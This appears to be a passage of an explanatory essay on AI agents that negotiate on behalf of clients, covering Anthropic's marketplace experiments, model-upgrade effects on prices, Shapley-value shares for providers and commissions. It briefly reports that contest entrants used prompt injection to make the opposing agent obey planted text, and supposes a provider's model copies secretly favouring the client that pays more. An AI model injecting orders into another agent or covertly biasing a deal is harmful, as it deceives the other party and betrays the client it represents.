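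Some entrants also used *prompt injection*, planting text in a message so that the other agent would treat it as an order. Vaccaro and colleagues list its effectiveness among the results that ordinary negotiation theory does not fully explain. Two copies of a model are presumably equally vulnerable, but only a client who thinks of using it benefits.

Instructions had much less effect in Project Deal, Anthropic's market for employees' belongings. Some participants asked for a hard bargainer, and others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Aggressive instructions did not make an item significantly more likely to sell. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, the difference was about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid no less than others. A client who wants more may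 do better to name a higher figure than to ask for tougher bargaining, although people who name higher figures may also own better things.

Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a finding by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) that an agent's performance depends on people's demographic characteristics and on how they prompt it. If that is right, some of the differences between clients affect the negotiation even when both sides use the same model.

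Differences in effort may explain part of the disagreement. Project Deal's participants described their wishes in an interview of less than ten minutes, and Claude turned the answers into instructions. The entrants at MIT competed for prizes, tested their agents in practice rounds and revised them. GPT-4o-mini also suited their purpose, because the organisers chose it partly for how faithfully it followed instructions. A purchasing department could put in that effort, but someone selling a bicycle probably wouldn't, so the client who makes more deals may still gain more when both sides use the same model.

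B can use instructions too. Liang and Xu point out that a principal who delegates can't change how much it loses by waiting but can choose how patient its agent acts. If B loses 3% a month by waiting and A loses 1%, B gets about 25 of the 100 in Rubinstein's game. If B's delegate could convince A's delegate that B also loses only 1%, B would get about 50. This works only if A's delegate doesn't know about B's loan, so it would fail between the two fully informed copies in the pump deal.

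### What a better model is worth

A could also switch to a different model from B's. Project Deal gives the clearest estimate of how much a difference between models is worth to the people they represent. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same 69 people and the same interviews. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Nobody could step in once trading began, and participants didn't know until the end which run was real or how the runs differed.

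For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20 and the median $12. The same folding bike sold between the same two people for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The same people also completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku.

A $2.50 difference in price can take a large part of a client's gain. If a seller would accept $15 and a buyer would pay $25, they have $10 to divide. A price of $20 splits it equally, and a price of $17.50 gives the buyer three quarters. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have been better at spotting good ones.

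The two effects nearly cancel. If they simply add up, as Anthropic's analysis assumed without testing, an item sold by one Opus agent to another fetches only 23 cents more than the same item sold by one Haiku agent to another. In that case, a better model affects the price mainly when the other side doesn't have it. Two clients could each have good reason to upgrade and still trade the bike at about the same price as before.

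Stanford researchers and their colleagues found a similar gap in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulates agents that shop for consumers and sell for merchants. According to Stanford HAI's summary, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's, while weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of their profit. The two figures can describe the same amount of money, because the first is a share of the price and the second is a share of the profit. If a shop buys a phone for $860 and sells it for $1,000, a 2% price cut takes $20 from its $140 profit, or about 14%.

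Using the same model as the other side doesn't protect a client from every mistake. In one of the study's cases, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The buyer's agent paid $900, a price that a copy acting for the seller would have had no reason to refuse.

A stronger agent can also increase the joint gains and still leave the other side's client worse off. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which agents divided items, bargained over treaties or decided together which projects to fund. They measured capability by the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers, and by how much reasoning each model could do before it replied. More capable agents raised the joint gains but also took more from weaker ones. Play shifted from fair to exploitative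 within the range of current frontier models.

When one client upgrades its model, the total gain can rise while the other client's payoff falls. Suppose clients A and B both use weak agents, which find 40 of a possible 60 and get 20 each. If A upgrades, the agents might find 50, with A taking 35. The total has risen by 10, but B's gain has fallen from 20 to 15. If B then switches to the same strong model, the agents might find 56 and get 28 each. B does best in this example by matching A's choice of model, which reduces A's gain from 35 to 28.

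More capable models don't always get better deals. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, differences between agents mattered less in the treaty game than in the other two, extra reasoning did not reliably bring better bargains, and more capable agents did not do steadily better when competition was high. Haggling over a price is among the most competitive kinds of bargaining, so the model with the best general scores may not win A the most money. Liang and Xu found that when the two sides use different models, the choice of company matters as much as the choice between a strong and a weak model from the same company. They expect differences between companies to persist but don't expect the rankings they found to hold for other models.

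Switching from B's model to a tougher one from another company might win A a larger share of any deal, but it would also make a deal less certain. Similar models wasted less of the dollar in the demand games described earlier.

### What a shared model leaves unequal

Two delegates with the same skill may know different amounts about their clients. In Project Swap, a market for books, Anthropic measured how well agents knew their clients' tastes. Participants talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and separately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with its client's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing, which Anthropic thought was surprisingly good for such a short chat. The agents then traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their clients.

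A poor briefing could cost A much more in the pump deal than in a trade of books, where it sends someone home with the wrong book. If A's manager forgets to mention the other manufacturer, A's delegate won't know to start from 40. Two copies using the same fair rule for splitting gains would then give A 50 instead of 70, and neither would have made a mistake given what it knew.

Clients may not notice such losses. In the survey after Project Deal, participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from the Opus run and 11 those from the Haiku run, a difference small enough to be chance. These people couldn't easily know what their agent might have got. A firm in A's position could, because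 it can compare the 50 with the 40 it had already been offered.

### Who gains and who loses

The table applies both comparisons to the pump deal. I assume that when the firms use different models, the better one wins two thirds of the gains for its client. Each cell gives A's figure, then B's.

| Without a shared model | What A and B get | Change if copies split the gains equally | Change if copies split the whole equally |
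|---|---|---|---|
| The firms always agree on 70 and 30 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | −20, +20 |
| The firms agree on 70 and 30 half the time | 55, 15 | +15, +15 | −5, +35 |
| A has the better model | 80, 20 | −10, +10 | −30, +30 |
| B has the better model | 60, 40 | +10, −10 | −10, +10 |

If the copies split the gains equally, sharing a model benefits the client who would have had the worse one. It also benefits clients whose deals would have failed, whatever their position. If the copies split the whole equally, B benefits in every row, even the last, where it gives up the better model. A benefits from that split only in extreme cases, such as when its own bargaining would have failed more than two thirds of the time or when B's model would have taken more than five sixths of the gains.

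The analysis so far assumes that the copies treat both clients alike, but many real models don't. If a model's copies favour the seller, as GPT-5.2's did in the supply-contract experiment, sharing that model helps whoever is selling. If sellers get 60% of the gains, a firm that buys as often as it sells still averages 50%, but a shopper, who almost always buys, gets only 40% on nearly every purchase. If a marketplace supplies the same model to both sides, its choice of model therefore matters most to people who are always on the same side.

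### Is it fair to level the two sides?

Levelling is easiest to defend when it removes a difference in skill. A buyer whose agent haggles badly pays more for the same phone, and nothing about the phone or the buyer's need for it justifies the extra cost. If better models cost more, people with less money would tend to get worse prices. It is fair to reply that A paid for its better model, just as clients pay for better lawyers, as long as B can't do the same. If both buy the better model, the price may end up about where it started, with both having spent more.

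Levelling the two clients' positions is harder to defend, because A gives up 40 when it signs with B, while B gives up nothing. Levelling might be justified if A's advantage is luck, and it may be, since A's pump design happens to suit two manufacturers while B's plant suits one product. But the same rule would apply to a firm that had spent years finding other customers.

The client with the weaker bargaining position is not always the poorer one. A could be a self-employed engineer with one good offer, and B a conglomerate with an idle plant. The equal split would then take 20 from the engineer and give it to the conglomerate. Job applicants could lose in the same way, since they often use a rival offer to ask for a higher salary. If copies of one model represent the applicant and the employer and split the value of hiring her equally, a rival offer helps her only if it is worth more than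 half that value. Applicants with no other offer would do better than they do now. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether we want to help people with fewer alternatives, and there are probably more direct ways to do that than through how an AI model bargains.

Ignoring outside options would also weaken the reason to look for them. Suppose it costs A 5 to find the other manufacturer, and A expects an offer of 40. If the copies split the gains, the offer raises A's payoff from 50 to 70, so the search is worth it. If they split the whole, A gets 50 with or without the offer, so it wouldn't spend the 5. Some of the lost searches would matter little, because they would only have moved money from B to A. But the other manufacturer might have been willing to pay 110, in which case A shouldn't sign with B at all, and would find that out only by asking.

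## Can the model provider capture the gains?

A provider that sells the same model to both firms could take some of the 60 from the pump deal by charging for each use or taking a commission. It could also use training and published policy to set the rule its copies use to divide the gains, which would help one firm at the other's expense even if the provider earned nothing extra. Or it could have its copies give a larger share to the client that pays it more.

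### What the provider adds to the deal

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a standard way to divide gains among three or more parties. Each party receives the average amount it would add to the total gains by joining the deal, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

Suppose first that A and B can't reach any deal without the provider, P. Whoever joins last then gets credit for the whole 60. Three parties can join in six orders, and each is last in two of them, so each gets a third of the 60, or 20. A could earn 40 anyway, so A ends up with 60 in total, while B and the provider get 20 each.

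Now suppose the firms' managers could reach a deal by themselves, but delay and missed opportunities would reduce the gains from 60 to 50. The table shows the credit in each order.

| Order of joining | A's credit | B's credit | P's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, P | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| B, A, P | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| A, P, B | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| P, A, B | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| B, P, A | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| P, B, A | 60 | 0 | 0 |
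| Average | 28.3 | 28.3 | 3.3 |

The provider's share falls from 20 to 3.3, and each firm gets 28.3.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It must divide all the gains, give interchangeable parties equal shares and give nothing to a party that adds nothing. And when two separate ventures are combined, each party must get the sum of its shares from the two. These conditions explain the provider's 3.3. The 60 can be treated as two ventures, the 50 that the firms could gain anyway and the 10 that also requires the provider. The provider adds nothing to the 50, so the firms split it equally. All three are equally necessary for the 10, so each gets a third of it. In general, if the firms could gain *w* by themselves, the provider gets (60 − *w*)/3.

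The Shapley value is one reasonable compromise, but the parties don't have to accept it. A provider might instead name a price. The firms would refuse any price above the value the provider adds, because they would do better on their own, but they might accept any price below it.

| What the firms could gain without the provider | Provider's Shapley share | Each firm's Shapley share | Most the provider could charge |
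|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 30 | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| 50 | 3.3 | 28.3 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The second row applies to firms whose own negotiators would reach a perfect deal half the time and no deal otherwise. A provider can take little from firms that bargain well without its model, whichever calculation we use.

How much a provider adds will depend partly on the work it does besides bargaining. A provider that introduced A to B, for example, could claim credit for the whole 60. The economists Shahidi and Rusak, in work presented through the National Bureau of Economic Research, expect AI agents to make trade cheaper and to lower the cost of finding out what people want, enforcing contracts and checking identities. They also expect some losses from new frictions, and they expect firms to compete to design and sell agents, which would limit what any one firm can charge.

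### Rival models

Suppose A and B can't reach a deal by themselves but could with a model from either of two providers. A provider now earns credit only if it joins after both firms and before its rival. That happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so each provider gets 5 and each firm gets 25. Three providers would get 2 each, and four would get 1 each.

Even these shares are probably too high for providers that compete on price. If one charges 5, the other can offer the same service for 4, and the undercutting can continue until the fee barely covers the cost of running the model. The Shapley value still assigns both providers a share because it averages over the hypothetical orders in which the parties could join, including some in which one provider joins before the other and has no competitor yet.

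Competition may do less to limit the provider's prices when both sides benefit from using the same model. Potter and colleagues found that similar models wasted less of the dollar they were dividing in a demand game, so a firm could lose something by switching alone. Suppose that two copies of any one model gain the full 60, but two different models gain only 52. If the gains are split equally, a firm that switches alone cuts its own gain from 30 to 26. The provider could charge each firm up to 4 more than a rival provider does, or 8 in total, before either firm would leave by itself. The firms could avoid the charge by switching together, which is easy for two firms to arrange but not for the millions of strangers who trade in a large online market.

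### Who bears a commission

A provider might charge 5% of the value of the deal, which is 5 in this example. If the copies take the fee into account and split the gains equally, it doesn't matter which firm pays it. The fee reduces the gains from 60 to 55, and the copies adjust the contract so that each firm gains 27.5. If they ignore the fee and split the whole 100 equally, the firm that pays it ends up with 45 and the other with 50.

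A commission on the value of the deal can also prevent deals. If A could earn 97 elsewhere, signing with B would add only 3, and a fee of 5 would leave the firms worse off than no deal. A commission on the *gains* would avoid this, but the provider would need to know the gains, and each client would have reason to understate them.

A provider that hosts both delegates might already know how large the gains are, because A's instructions include the 40 and B's include the fact that B has no other partner. It could use this information to set a separate fee for each deal, just below the most that the firms would pay. If it charged everybody the same fee, it would have to leave them more of the gains.

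### What AI companies charge

OpenAI has already tried to take a commission. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside ChatGPT. Axios (2025) reported that OpenAI charged merchants a share of each sale and charged consumers nothing. According to Fortune (2026), the service was prone to errors and the fee kept many merchants from adopting it. OpenAI retired it in March 2026.

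In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay for purchases without seeing the user's card details. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases for now. The user approves each purchase, and businesses still set their own prices. The wallet is initially open only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, a paid plan, so OpenAI earns subscription revenue from the wallet's users.

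This history loosely fits the Shapley calculation. Merchants could already sell through their own websites, so Instant Checkout added little to many of their sales, and they had little reason to pay for it. But the errors may also have put them off, and companies often waive fees at first to attract users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. If many of them came to shop only through their agents, merchants would lose more by refusing to pay. Suppose a merchant and a customer share gains of 60 and would have found each other five times out of six without the provider. Then *w* is 50 and the provider's Shapley share is 3.3. If they would have done so only one time in six, *w* is 10 and the provider's share is 16.7.

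Merchants can also turn agents away. Constantin reports that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its site. The courts have not settled whether a store may do this. The commentary *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon et al., 2026) describes Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can place orders for its user. A federal judge blocked Comet from the store. In August 2026 an appeals court vacated that order, reasoning that the person who instructs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, but the case continues. If stores lose the right to refuse agents, they will have one less way to resist a provider's fee.

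In each case, an agent bought at a price a merchant had set, so these cases are not evidence of what a provider could charge two clients whose agents bargain with each other.

### Selling an advantage to both sides

A provider might earn more by offering each side a stronger model than the other has. In Project Deal, the stronger Claude model was worth about $2.50 an item to either side. If it cost $2 extra per item, each side would have a reason to pay whether or not the other did. If both paid, their advantages would nearly cancel, and the provider would collect $4 per item, about a fifth of the average price.

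The price differences were observed, but the $2 fee is hypothetical. When Anthropic asked participants whether they would pay for an agent like this, 46% said yes, but nobody had to pay, and the question wasn't about upgrades. A rival with an equally good model could charge less than $2, which would again limit what the provider could charge.

### Setting the rule of division

In the pump deal, the rule the copies follow can move more money than a fee would. If they split the whole equally instead of splitting the gains, 20 moves from A to B. The provider receives none of that 20, but how it earns money may give it a reason to prefer one rule.

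| How the provider earns money | What it would want its copies to do |
|---|---|
| A flat subscription | Satisfy both clients enough to keep them |
| A fixed fee for each deal | Close as many deals as possible |
| A percentage of the price | Close deals at high prices |
| A charge for the amount of text | Negotiate at length |

A provider that charges a fixed fee per deal would not want its copies to split the whole equally once A's outside offer exceeded 50, because A would take that offer instead. It would prefer deal-me-out or an equal split of the gains, since copies that follow either rule close every profitable deal.

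A provider that charged a percentage of the price would have a weak incentive to favour sellers. In the sale of the folding bike, suppose the seller's limit is $40 and the buyer's is $70. On a 10% commission, the provider earns $5.50 if the copies settle in the middle at $55 and $7 if they settle at the buyer's limit. The higher price would earn the provider an extra $1.50 and cost the buyer an extra $15. A provider would favour sellers in this way only if it expected few buyers to leave.

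All of this is reasoning about incentives. Some companies' models favoured sellers or buyers in Liang and Xu's self-play experiment, but the experiment doesn't show that any company intended this.

### What providers say about the other side

Anthropic has been consulting law firms on how agents should negotiate for people, according to the *Financial Times*, which cites people with knowledge of the talks. Colliander (2026) summarises the report in a Swedish news article, *AI ska förhandla din lön*. Anthropic wants to understand how lawyers pursue a client's interests while keeping the outcome reasonable. The negotiations it has in mind include haggling over goods, customer service disputes and asking for a better salary. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper.

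One idea is to have the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's mandate and the rules it must follow. Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check with its client during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of other agents.

A signed mandate could settle some of the questions that the pump deal raises. A could require its delegate to start from the offer of 40, never accept less and never threaten to sue. A would then know which rule it was paying for, but B would know only if the two firms exchanged mandates or the provider published a standard one. And if A's mandate requires splitting the gains while B's requires splitting the whole, the copies would still lack a common rule.

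An agent that cares about the other side may do nearly as well for its client as a ruthless one, at least in some markets. In Project Swap, Anthropic's book market, the company told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also see that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Anthropic's cheapest model to a stronger one improved its results by about six times that amount. But people who swap books can often both get what they want, whereas in a straight division of 100, anything one delegate concedes out of concern for the other side is a loss to its own client.

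Anthropic's researchers compare agents with human representatives, whose duties are clearer. A US stockbroker must look for the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Such rules would protect A from a careless or incompetent delegate. They wouldn't cover how a delegate should treat B, so two copies could both pass and still divide the 100 either way. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

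Other researchers would change the market instead of the agent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly among agents and warns that agent markets could make inequality worse. An auction would help A if several manufacturers wanted its design, but it would do little for two firms that have only each other to deal with, because there would be no competing bidders.

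A provider that sets the rule may also be held responsible for it. Manchon and co-authors cite the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who observed that people find market outcomes easier to bear when nobody in particular set the price. They point to RealPage, whose software landlords have used to set rents. The US Justice Department sued RealPage as well as the landlords, and a settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar the company from feeding its models competitors' current private data. The case concerned coordination among competing landlords rather than one model serving both sides of a deal, but it suggests that a court might hold a software company responsible for prices that its customers agreed to.

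### Favouring the client that pays more

Suppose A secretly pays the provider 5 to make the copies give A 80 of the 100 instead of 70. A and the provider each gain 5, and B loses 10. If B found out, it would leave, and the provider would lose the 50 it expects to earn from B in future. The arrangement is profitable for the provider only if the chance that B finds out is below 10%.

B would probably not find out from a single deal, because 20 is better than nothing and B would not know that it might have had 30. An outsider could find out by running the model thousands of times, swapping the two clients' positions and comparing the results. The test would work only if the provider gave the tester the same model it gives its clients.

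Hidden price differences have come to light this way. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, two advocacy groups, had 437 volunteers order the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. Manchon recounts that at one supermarket a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Instacart replied that its tests were limited and random and used no personal data, and it ended them within two weeks. These are observed prices, but they come from a company testing what people would pay, not from an AI model that favoured one of its clients.

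A provider could more easily sell its favour before the bargaining starts, when an agent chooses whom to deal with. Suppose A has never heard of B and asks its delegate to find a manufacturer. B would gain 30 from being chosen. Another manufacturer would pay A 40 for the licence and keep 35 for itself. If the provider sells its recommendation to the highest bidder, the other manufacturer wins by paying slightly more than 30. A gets 40 instead of 70, the provider gets about 30, and the other manufacturer keeps about 5. The three get 75 in total, whereas A and B would have had 100.

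Manchon and co-authors argue that shoppers are already exposed to this. Someone who searches Amazon can see which listings are sponsored and scroll past them, but someone who sends an agent gets a short list with an explanation and can't tell which products the agent dropped or whether a seller paid for a place on the list. They describe this as a weakness in how agents work but don't measure how often providers exploit it. A firm that has already found its partner, as A has found B in the original example, is much less exposed.

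### One estate agent for buyer and seller

The closest human comparison is *dual agency* in property sales, where one estate agent represents both the buyer and the seller. Suppose the seller pays a 5% commission, which two agents would normally share equally. A buyer with a different agent offers $430,000 for the house, which would earn the seller's agent $10,750. The seller's agent also represents a buyer who offers $415,000. If that offer wins, the agent keeps the full commission of $20,750.

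The agent earns $10,000 more from the lower offer, while the seller receives $14,250 less after commission. Once both clients are committed to the deal, the agent has much less reason to care about the price, because each extra $1,000 earns it only $50. These figures show the agent's incentive but don't measure how much dual agency changes sale prices.

The incentive to choose the wrong partner applies to AI models only if the provider earns more when both sides are its customers. It would if it charged each side a fee per deal, but not if it charged a flat subscription. An estate agent who serves both sides also knows what both have said in confidence, whereas each copy of a model sees only its own instructions unless the provider connects them. However, a dishonest estate agent can harm only a few clients a year, while a bias in a widely used model would affect every deal its copies negotiate.

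Uber's fares and driver pay provide a comparison based on observed prices. Manchon and co-authors cite researchers at the University of Oxford who, with the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange, analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers in Britain between 2016 and 2024. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, while drivers' hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation and before costs, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber's share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%, and on some trips it was more than half. Uber said it did not recognise the figures. The data cover a small fraction of its drivers, and comparing earlier and later years can't rule out other causes.

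Uber can widen its share because it sets both what the passenger pays and what the driver earns, and each sees only one figure. In the pump deal, both firms sign the same contract and can see how the 100 is divided. A provider that wanted a margin like Uber's would have to handle the payments itself and keep each firm from seeing the other's side of the deal.
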